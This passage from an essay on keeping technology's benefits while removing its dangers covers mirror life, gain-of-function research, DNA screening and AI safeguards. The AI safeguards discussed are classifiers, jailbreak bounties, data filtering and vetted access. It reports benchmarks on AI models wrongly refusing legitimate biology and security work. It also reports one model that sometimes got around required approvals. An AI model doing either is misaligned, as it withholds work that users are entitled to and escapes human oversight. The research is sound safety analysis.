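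Substitution can also introduce a new danger. In the 1930s refrigerator makers replaced poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of them. The new refrigerators were safer for the households that bought them, but the gases they used created a global danger. Anyone who proposes a substitute should therefore compare all the risks of both options, not just check that the original risk is gone.

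### Factories without free-living replicators

A danger is easiest to remove before anyone has built the technology, as with the nanotechnology that Joy and Kurzweil argued about. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler described the danger of runaway replicators, nicknamed "grey goo". In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody needs such machines.

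Replication had seemed necessary because one microscopic machine makes almost nothing. If it and its copies could all copy themselves, there would soon be enough of them to build useful things. Drexler and Phoenix proposed a fixed factory instead, perhaps small enough to stand on a desk. Tiny machines bolted in place inside it would make small parts, and other machines would join these into larger ones. An owner who wanted more capacity could order the factory to build another. If every factory built one more each day, there would be 1,024 after ten days. Production would grow as fast as with free-living replicators, but only while people supplied power, purified chemicals and instructions.

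To multiply in a forest, a machine would also have to move around, find and process raw materials, get its own energy and carry a full set of instructions. A factory owner has no use for these abilities, and building them in would be difficult. According to Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper's message is that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. The safer design is also the more economical one, as with the Bhopal tank.

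Users would lose only products that have to multiply outdoors, such as machines that spread through an oil spill to clean it up. The design does not stop somebody from building a free-living replicator on purpose, so Drexler and Phoenix also wanted a ban on anything resembling one. They thought new weapons were a bigger concern, since they would be easier to build and governments would be more willing to pay for them. A factory that could make almost anything cheaply could also make weapons cheaply, and bolting its machines in place would not prevent this.

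Nobody has built such a factory, so the argument rests on engineering principles. Still, it showed that following the Foresight Institute's guideline against devices that can replicate in a natural environment would mean giving up very little of what people hoped to gain from nanotechnology. Kurzweil had praised this guideline.

### Mirror molecules without mirror organisms

Biologists face a similar choice today. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one. Its proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, while most of its important sugars are "right-handed". Chemists can make the opposite forms, and these mirror molecules can be useful as drugs because our enzymes can't easily break them down and our immune systems mostly don't react to them.

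More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 Straits Times commentary from the National University of Singapore. One of them, etelcalcetide, is made almost entirely of such amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients.

A whole bacterium made of mirror molecules could be catastrophic for the same reason the drugs are useful. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to recognize it, and most antibiotics would have little or no effect. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned of these dangers in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves.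 The group judged that the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

Some of this is extrapolation. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients than its ordinary relatives, and nobody can confirm how well it would spread without the risk of making one. But the argument relies on what is known about how immune systems recognize bacteria, so the mechanism half of Shue's threshold likelihood has reasonable support. The other half also has some support, because the necessary techniques keep improving. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, built from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the Singapore commentary doesn't count it as alive.

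The proposed measure would allow work on mirror molecules but forbid the creation of mirror organisms that can reproduce. This keeps the medical benefits, which come from molecules that resist breakdown, such as the drug etelcalcetide. These molecules can't multiply, as something would have to do to cause the catastrophe. Attendees at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) likewise saw significant opportunities and few risks in mirror molecules.

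By not making mirror bacteria, scientists would give up a remarkable achievement and whatever they would have learned from it. They would also give up the chance to produce mirror drugs cheaply in these bacteria, as companies now produce insulin in ordinary ones. This could matter because mirror molecules are expensive to make. Left-handed glucose, patented decades ago as a calorie-free sweetener, never reached the shops because it cost too much to produce. Cheaper chemical methods may recover some of this loss.

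Support for the measure grew in 2026. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that self-replicating mirror life carried extraordinarily high risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. But no binding global ban exists, and the American policy doesn't cover privately funded work.

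A ban on mirror life by one country would not be enough. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that mirror life could be a global catastrophic risk whoever creates it, and recommends that the United States work with China in particular. It also advises against secrecy, because scientists in many countries have the relevant materials and skills, and secret programmes would make governments suspicious of one another.

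The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers questioned moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible. But a ban would disrupt the least now, while no patients or companies depend on mirror organisms. The researchers' doubts are more persuasive if a moratorium would also stop useful research, which depends on what governments choose to prohibit.

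### Other ways to study influenza

The dispute over bird flu research is about whether safer work could replace it. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely spreads between people, but about 60% of those with known infections had died. Biologists call such work "gain-of-function" research because the virus gains an ability.

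Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger from a moderate research programme. American laboratories at the second-highest level of biological safety had about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten such laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). If an infected worker had a 10% chance of starting an extensive outbreak, the programme would have about a 2% chance of causing one.

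As alternatives, they proposed studying single viral proteins instead of whole viruses, modelling the proteins on computers, and comparing bird viruses with seasonal human ones, to which people already have some immunity. They also recommended work that could save lives without explaining how flu spreads, such as a vaccine against all strains, new antiviral drugs and faster vaccine production. They argued that the alternative experiments usually cost less, so scientists could test many more variants.

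Fouchier and Kawaoka responded in CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*. Fouchier objected to the estimate of danger because it was based on 11 infections in seven years, none of which involved a virus or spread to anyone else. He called the alternative research important but said it could never settle on its own how bird viruses adapt to mammals. Kawaoka added that H5N1 multiplies faster than seasonal flu and infects different tissues, so data from seasonal viruses could be seriously misleading. He said the ferret experiments showed that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which gave governments a reason to keep stockpiling vaccines.

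Scientists who study other viruses had similar worries. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric discussed an attempt to test drugs against SARS safely. A team had put one SARS protein into a harmless virus and infected mice with it. A drug aimed at that protein failed to protect the mice, but perhaps only because the stand-in virus behaved differently from SARS, so such a result could lead researchers to abandon a drug that works.

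Lipsitch and Galvani conceded in their reply, which CIDRAP published, that the alternatives might not answer exactly the same scientific question. They had already written that a full understanding of how flu spreads between people would eventually require studies with whole viruses. But they argued that answering the question isn't an end in itself, and that only saving lives could justify an experiment that puts lives at risk. They also pointed out that the United States had already stockpiled tens of millions of doses of H5N1 vaccine, so Kawaoka's experiments supported an existing policy.

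The two sides were therefore judging the alternatives against different benefits. The alternatives can provide only part of the knowledge of what makes H5N1 spread between mammals, but they may prevent as many influenza deaths as the experiments would, or more. American funding rules at the time defined the benefit as knowledge. They allowed the experiments if no safer method could answer "the same scientific question", and almost any experiment passes that test if its designer words the question precisely enough. Lives saved is the better measure for judging whether there is a duty to use the alternatives, since it is what the public gets in return for the risk. But it tends to undervalue basic research, whose uses often appear only decades later.

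A weakened virus offered a middle way. The virologist Michael Imperiale told the workshop that researchers could make these experiments safer with "a little bit of imagination". A group that included Adolfo García-Sastre had engineered a flu strain that could still multiply and spread in ferrets but was weaker in mice, and presumably in people. Kawaoka agreed that this was promising. The strain let researchers experiment with a whole, living virus while removing some of the danger to people, so it came much closer than a single protein to answering the original question.

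The American government suspended funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017 after case-by-case review. Its July 2026 policy goes further by barring agencies from funding research that is likely to have one of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if it could also seriously harm society. An independent panel must review borderline projects before they can get federal money. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as ruling out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

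CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy because it defines some categories so broadly that it will impede work on infectious diseases. The society would rather fund safer laboratories and better training, which means relying on containment. The policy does allow researchers to develop essential vaccines and treatments. How much useful research it stops will depend largely on how the panel treats borderline cases, such as adapting a virus to mice to test a drug.

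### Bacteria that die outside the laboratory

Containment also worked for early genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genes from other species into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain, perhaps one carrying a gene from a cancer-causing virus, would infect a laboratory worker and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

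They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskiest experiments would have to wait. For the others, the conference recommended physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and a biological barrier, which was to use bacteria so weak that they would die if they escaped. Because the bacteria stay weak even if a worker forgets to close a cabinet, the biological barrier resembles Kletz's inherently safer design.

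Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, produced the best-known weakened strain. It couldn't grow without substances that researchers supplied and that are scarce in the gut, where bile would also kill it. In 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required such strains for some experiments. At most one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law, but the NIH made them a condition of its grants. Wolinetz (2024) testified to the U.S. Senate that scientists often take them as seriously as a legal requirement.

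The measure slowed the research but did not stop it. Curtiss needed more than a year to make the weakened strain because his early versions survived better than he had expected, and other researchers found the finished strain slow and difficult to grow. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco used it to copy rat insulin genes. A year later other researchers had bacteria making human insulin, and American regulators approved the insulin as a medicine in 1982.

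No epidemic from altered *E. coli* followed. Fouchier credits Asilomar with this kind of safety record and says the containment practices scientists agreed on there are working very well. But the record is weak evidence that the weakened strain prevented a disaster, because there may not have been one without it. Later tests suggested that even the ordinary laboratory strain survives poorly in the gut, and NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

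The precaution was still reasonable in 1975. Nobody knew how large the danger was, and the research had enormous promise, so delaying some of it by a year or two was much better than banning it. NIH could easily drop requirements once evidence showed they were unnecessary, but nobody could have reversed an epidemic caused by an escaped organism. Asilomar had one advantage that later cases may lack, because only a few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public money.

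### Checking orders for DNA

Containment protects against accidents but does little against people who intend to cause harm. Screening DNA orders is meant to stop them. Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies, and someone might order genetic material from a dangerous virus. Nobody can now withdraw the published 1918 flu genome, but a company can still refuse to make DNA from it.

A company that screens orders compares each requested DNA sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms before shipping. If it finds a match, an expert checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. A vaccine researcher at a known institute will normally get the order after a delay, but an unknown buyer with no good explanation won't. Most customers order harmless sequences and don't notice the screening.

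This takes little work. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders and its software flags 1% of them. If an expert spends an hour on each of the 100 flagged orders, the review time averages 36 seconds per order received. Even if 99 of the flagged customers turn out to be honest, the company keeps their business and only delays their orders. A ban on selling such sequences would have stopped those 99 customers from buying them at all.

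A buyer can avoid screening by going to a supplier that doesn't do it. In 2009 leading companies formed a consortium to screen orders, but membership was voluntary, and screening adds a cost that competitors can avoid. In 2024 the White House issued a framework for screening sales of DNA and of the desktop machines that make it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains. The government meant to enforce it by requiring researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that follow it. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but a private buyer may still use one that doesn't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. That December the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union.

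Screening that works today may also need continual updates to keep up with AI. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software failed to recognize them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

The American policy of July 2026 makes screening more important. With some exceptions for foreign partners, it lets researchers design new biological agents on a computer and restricts federally funded work only when they propose to make them. Making them will often involve ordering DNA, so the supplier is well placed to stop a dangerous project, including a private one that the policy doesn't cover. In October 2026 the Singapore commentary still called for DNA and RNA screening as a safeguard against mirror life.

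### Choosing which technology comes first

When people can't remove a technology's dangers, contain them, or keep the technology from the wrong people, they may still be able to have protection ready first. Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in 2002. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as long as possible.

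In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies protect people from the effects of another technology, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself less harmful. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal-fired power stations. Low-emission energy is their main evidence that governments can speed up some technologies to reduce the harm from others. They renamed the idea in a later version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

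Speeding up a defence against a dangerous technology can be better than delaying the technology. Suppose that a useful but dangerous technology will arrive in 2030 and a defence against it in 2035. The technology carries a 0.4% risk of catastrophe each year without the defence and 0.1% with it. The total risk from 2030 to 2035 is then about 2%. If government funding brings the defence forward by four years, only one of those five years is unprotected, and the total risk falls to about 0.8%. Delaying the technology by four years would lower the risk further, to 0.4%, but people would lose four years of its benefits.

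The calculation assumes that someone knows which technology is dangerous and which is protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that this is usually clear. His example is a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but may make a country more willing to attack first because it feels safe. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who gives it only to his own side. Informed people often tell Nielsen that it is obvious whether a particular technology is dangerous or protective, but they disagree about which it is.

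Bostrom's original paper recommended developing superintelligence early, despite its dangers, partly because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology. The paper also listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, but Nielsen thinks surveillance is more likely to increase it. He suspects that people tend to classify technologies by the danger that worries them most at the time. He recommends repeated assessments by independent people with different views. He does not doubt the classification of simple cases such as flame-retardant building materials.

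Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Bostrom had argued that governments probably can't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach could be fatal. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. An imperfect ban can delay a dangerous technology long enough for people to finish a defence. Sandbrink and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, concluding that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and that the strategy may still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

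### When one feature does both

Each of these searches depends on finding a benefit that doesn't need the dangerous feature. If most of the benefits need it, removing it means giving up far more than the modest sacrifice the argument for a duty covers.

The danger and the use are hard to separate when scientists study what would make a particular flu virus spread between mammals. The ability to spread is both the danger and the object of study, so an experiment without it can give only indirect evidence. More ordinary work has the same problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined studies in which a pathogen gains an ability and studies in which it loses one, and found the two closely intertwined. For instance, a virus that scientists adapt to grow well for a vaccine has gained a function, but it often becomes worse at multiplying elsewhere. About a quarter of the publications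 CSET identified were related to vaccines. A rule against every gain of function would therefore block some of the work that makes viruses safer.

In mirror biology, too, a drug is easy to distinguish from a bacterium, but the tools for making them overlap. According to BBC Science Focus, many researchers regard a mirror ribosome as the milestone to watch. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror version might let companies make long mirror proteins for medicine much more cheaply, but it would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. If governments ban only the finished organism, almost everything needed to make one may already exist by the time the ban applies. Banning the ribosome as well would give up some of the medical benefits. Scientists have not agreed on where the limit should be.

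The Singapore commentary suggests increasing scrutiny in steps instead of setting a single cutoff. Work on small mirror molecules would continue freely, while projects that combine several of the abilities a mirror organism needs would face closer review. This keeps more of the benefits than an early ban and gives more warning than a late one, but it works only if reviewers can see what laboratories, including private ones, are doing.

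When a technology's dangerous features can't be separated from its useful ones, another response is to limit who can use it. A DNA company can't make a dangerous sequence harmless and still useful to a vaccine laboratory, so it asks who is ordering the sequence. The designers of safeguards for AI models face the same difficulty, because knowledge of biology helps both students and attackers. Limiting access doesn't remove the danger if an honest customer's work could accidentally cause a catastrophe, as critics of gain-of-function research fear. The people responsible then have to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of continuing the work.

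## Measures for AI models and what they cost in use

A language model can explain how a virus enters a cell, which is as useful to someone planning an epidemic as it is to a vaccine researcher. Knowledge with both good and harmful applications is called dual-use. Google DeepMind says it aims to block misuse while keeping the benefits of dual-use work, and Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting the same. A company can screen what people ask and what the model answers, keep dangerous material out of the model's training, or offer the full model only to people it has vetted. Each measure adds computation, wrongly refuses some requests, makes the model less skilled or loses users, and researchers can at least partly measure these effects.

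Some researchers want developers to go further and build a less autonomous kind of AI. The cost of that is much harder to measure.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off.

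To train the classifiers, Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry but forbade purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then produced example conversations about both permitted and forbidden subjects, and the classifiers learned from these. When a new danger appears, the researchers can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

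The classifiers mainly defend against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The most worrying kind works on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak of that kind against an early version. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it would have made the model useless for many people.

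An improved version inconvenienced users far less. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The outsiders never attacked this version, so these figures can't simply be combined with the earlier result. It also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers refused about 1.7% of traffic.

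Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the computation down. Their newest system starts with a very simple check, called a probe, on the calculations that the model is already doing as it writes, which costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The researchers compared it with three other systems:

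| System | Computation (older classifiers = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

If the older classifiers still add about 24% to the cost of running a model, as they did in 2025, the newest add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system, down from 0.073% when they measured the older one themselves. The improvement looks larger in their comparison because they use the 2025 figure of 0.38% for the older system.

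The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. It is an average over all users and doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, but they give no rate for scientists. Suppose biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all of the refusals. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of their requests are refused, and a biologist's project that needed ten answers would have about a 40% chance of at least one refusal.

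### Refusals of legitimate work

Two studies in 2026 looked at people whose requests AI models are especially likely to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would help with protein design, which researchers use to develop medicines. They work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had noticed that one provider's models refused tasks that another's did fluently. They wrote 141 requests in sets of three. Within a set the task stayed the same, but the protein came from the human body, from a dangerous germ, or from something under tighter control, such as a regulated toxin.

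In May 2026, 19 models each received every request five times. Some models refused less than 1% of the requests and one refused about 95%. How much help a biologist loses therefore depends heavily on which company's model she uses.

A low refusal rate may reflect good judgment or no safeguards, so Weidener and colleagues added 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. All four Claude models refused them every time. Three models, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused about 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96%, which fits the company's aim of blocking misuse, but its lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused only 45%. The lower rate matters less if the lighter model is less capable of providing dangerous information.

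They also scored how well each model told risky requests from harmless ones, by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of the riskiest requests it refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and refused no larger a share of the riskiest requests. The score counts every refusal in the riskiest group as correct, but some of those requests asked for a protein that binds to a toxin, which is also how someone might design an antidote.

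Security specialists have a similar problem, because they have to study attacks to stop them. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests from an American contest in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 failed to help with 12.2% of the requests, where vague advice counted as a failure. The failure rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to break into, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading activity logs.

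Words such as "exploit" raised the failure rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. The rate was also higher for students who explained that they were authorized defenders (21.8%) than for those who didn't (11.6%), perhaps because attackers make the same claim. The models studied are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

A longer-lasting difficulty is that models can respond to how a request is introduced rather than what it asks for. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three leading models that refused one request but accepted another asking for exactly the same actions after a different introduction. It proposes that developers judge the content instead, weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack and how much damage could follow against the value to defenders and how often legitimate users need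 such help. Developers would also consider how technically difficult the task is. This is close to the balancing that courts do in negligence cases, and users would gain nothing by inventing a convincing reason for a request.

### A wide margin around the danger

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it deliberately accepted many wrong refusals. It gave a small group of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it set the public model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's was much larger than in any of its earlier releases.

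When the system blocked users, it usually passed their requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they still got an answer. They lost only the difference in capability between the two models, which is much less than they would have lost from an outright refusal.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions. The figure is another average, and it includes requests that the classifiers were right to block. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests the system sent even routine work on responding to break-ins to the weaker model. That is one person's early experience, but it suggests that these sessions were very unevenly spread.

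Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks, where a query goes to a weaker model, by about 85%. People who wanted to understand a laboratory result or study for an exam gained most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

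The next version allows a more direct estimate of the share of benefits retained. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, for one model under two levels of safeguards. The public version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8%, and the restricted version, Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9%, so the public version kept about 92% of the restricted version's score. Since the underlying model is identical, the safeguards are the obvious explanation for the gap. But a test score is only a rough stand-in for benefits, and a coding test doesn't measure how much less useful the safeguards make the model for virologists.

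Fable 5.1 also lets users search for weaknesses in software, but not write programs that exploit them. Mainly because of such changes, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security classifiers. In its safety report on the model, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses and were more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

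Safeguards can also drive users away by requiring that their data be stored. Forrester reports that Fable 5 came with mandatory 30-day storage of all traffic, a problem for a hospital or law firm that has promised confidentiality. Anthropic later let eligible customers use the model without storage while it built a system that keeps the records under the customer's control.

Fable 5 also restricted work on developing advanced language models, at first without notifying the user. AI researchers objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then apologized, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Hiding a restriction harms users more, because someone who doesn't know about it can't decide to switch to another model and may rely on a worse answer.

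### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Classifiers run on the developer's computers, so they can't protect a model that anyone may download and alter. For these "open-weight" models, developers need a safeguard inside the model. One approach is to leave dangerous information out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This follows Trevor Kletz's advice to chemical engineers to keep as little hazardous material in a plant as possible.

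In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering material related to biological weapons out of training data. They searched the training documents for a list of warning terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in, and the rest could go to a small language model trained to tell worrying texts from ordinary biology. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

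They then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and was trained on about 550 billion words and word fragments. The strictest filter skipped the second check and removed every document with two warning terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage. Using the second check in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5%.

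The filtering worked well on the researchers' chosen test, a set of questions about biology relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On one format of the questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such material, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability in the filtered models, which also did about as well as before in school and college biology. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics, where a doctor would most expect a loss, out of the biology comparison because those subjects overlap too much with what the filter removes. One group of the weapons-related questions concerns viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. Failing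 those questions counts as a gain in safety, even though it also makes the model less useful to gene therapists.

The models were also much weaker than leading ones, and the questions tested knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be useful for models that stay on a company's computers, because the company could connect a restricted library for trusted users and give everyone else only the filtered model.

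Other researchers have looked for ways to keep both a filtered model and a complete one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public the filtered model and trusted users the complete one, and finds that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that gathers dual-use knowledge in one part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part, so a single training run produces models with and without the knowledge. So far this is a proof of concept, tested by removing Spanish, or biology learned from Wikipedia, from models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills.

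Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which larger models lost more of the targeted skill than smaller ones. This is an advantage only where honest people have little use for the skill. The same paper discusses Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers excluded viral genomes from its training. Nobody knows how much this precaution reduced Evo 2's performance. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the loss from filtering because they also trained an unfiltered model, but a second training run would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

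### Access for vetted users

A classifier processes only text, so it can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who uses the same words. Vetting adds information about who is asking. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure.

The practice of giving verified users wider access grew quickly in 2026 as models became better at finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February. By April, Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reports, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies can apply through an OpenAI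 representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users meet fewer obstacles in dual-use work. The most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went first to a limited group of security companies, organizations and researchers. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a similar limited preview of its successor.

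Anthropic went further that April and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. Access is now less restricted, since the public can use the Fable models. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate programmes for the advanced capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2.

Vetting can give legitimate users back almost everything that a classifier blocks, but only after a company admits them. The number of people admitted doesn't show how many honest applicants the company turned away, or how many never applied because they work alone or have no institution to vouch for them. Access can also depend on location. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only a set of organizations in the United States could use it, although the company was working with the government to widen access. A hospital in Kenya would have had to defend itself with the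 public model, even though it faces the same attackers as a hospital in Ohio.

Access limits aimed at some users can shut out all of them when a company can't tell its users apart, as happened in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reported a gap in Fable 5's security safeguards, and the American government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

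Anthropic says the suspension prevented very little, because weaker models already on the market could identify the same software weaknesses in its tests. If that is right, the suspension gave up all of the benefits of Fable 5 for almost no reduction in risk. The company also closed the gap with a new classifier, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

### Building tools instead of general agents

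Screening, filtering and vetting mainly protect against people who would misuse a model. They do much less to stop a model from pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. That danger comes mostly from agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes get around the approvals it was supposed to wait for, although it behaved better than Mythos 5 on most measures.

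In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose an alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. A biologist could ask which of several proteins probably causes a disease, but the system would not order chemicals, run experiments or pursue any aim of its own.

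Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) instead bases the limit on whether a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is most worried about systems that combine all three. He wants nobody to build highly capable ones until developers can guarantee that they are secure. A system that is strong in only one or two of these respects would count as a tool. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but can only drive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. On its website, Aguirre's campaign, also called Keep the Future Human, promises the benefits of AI "without unacceptable risks".

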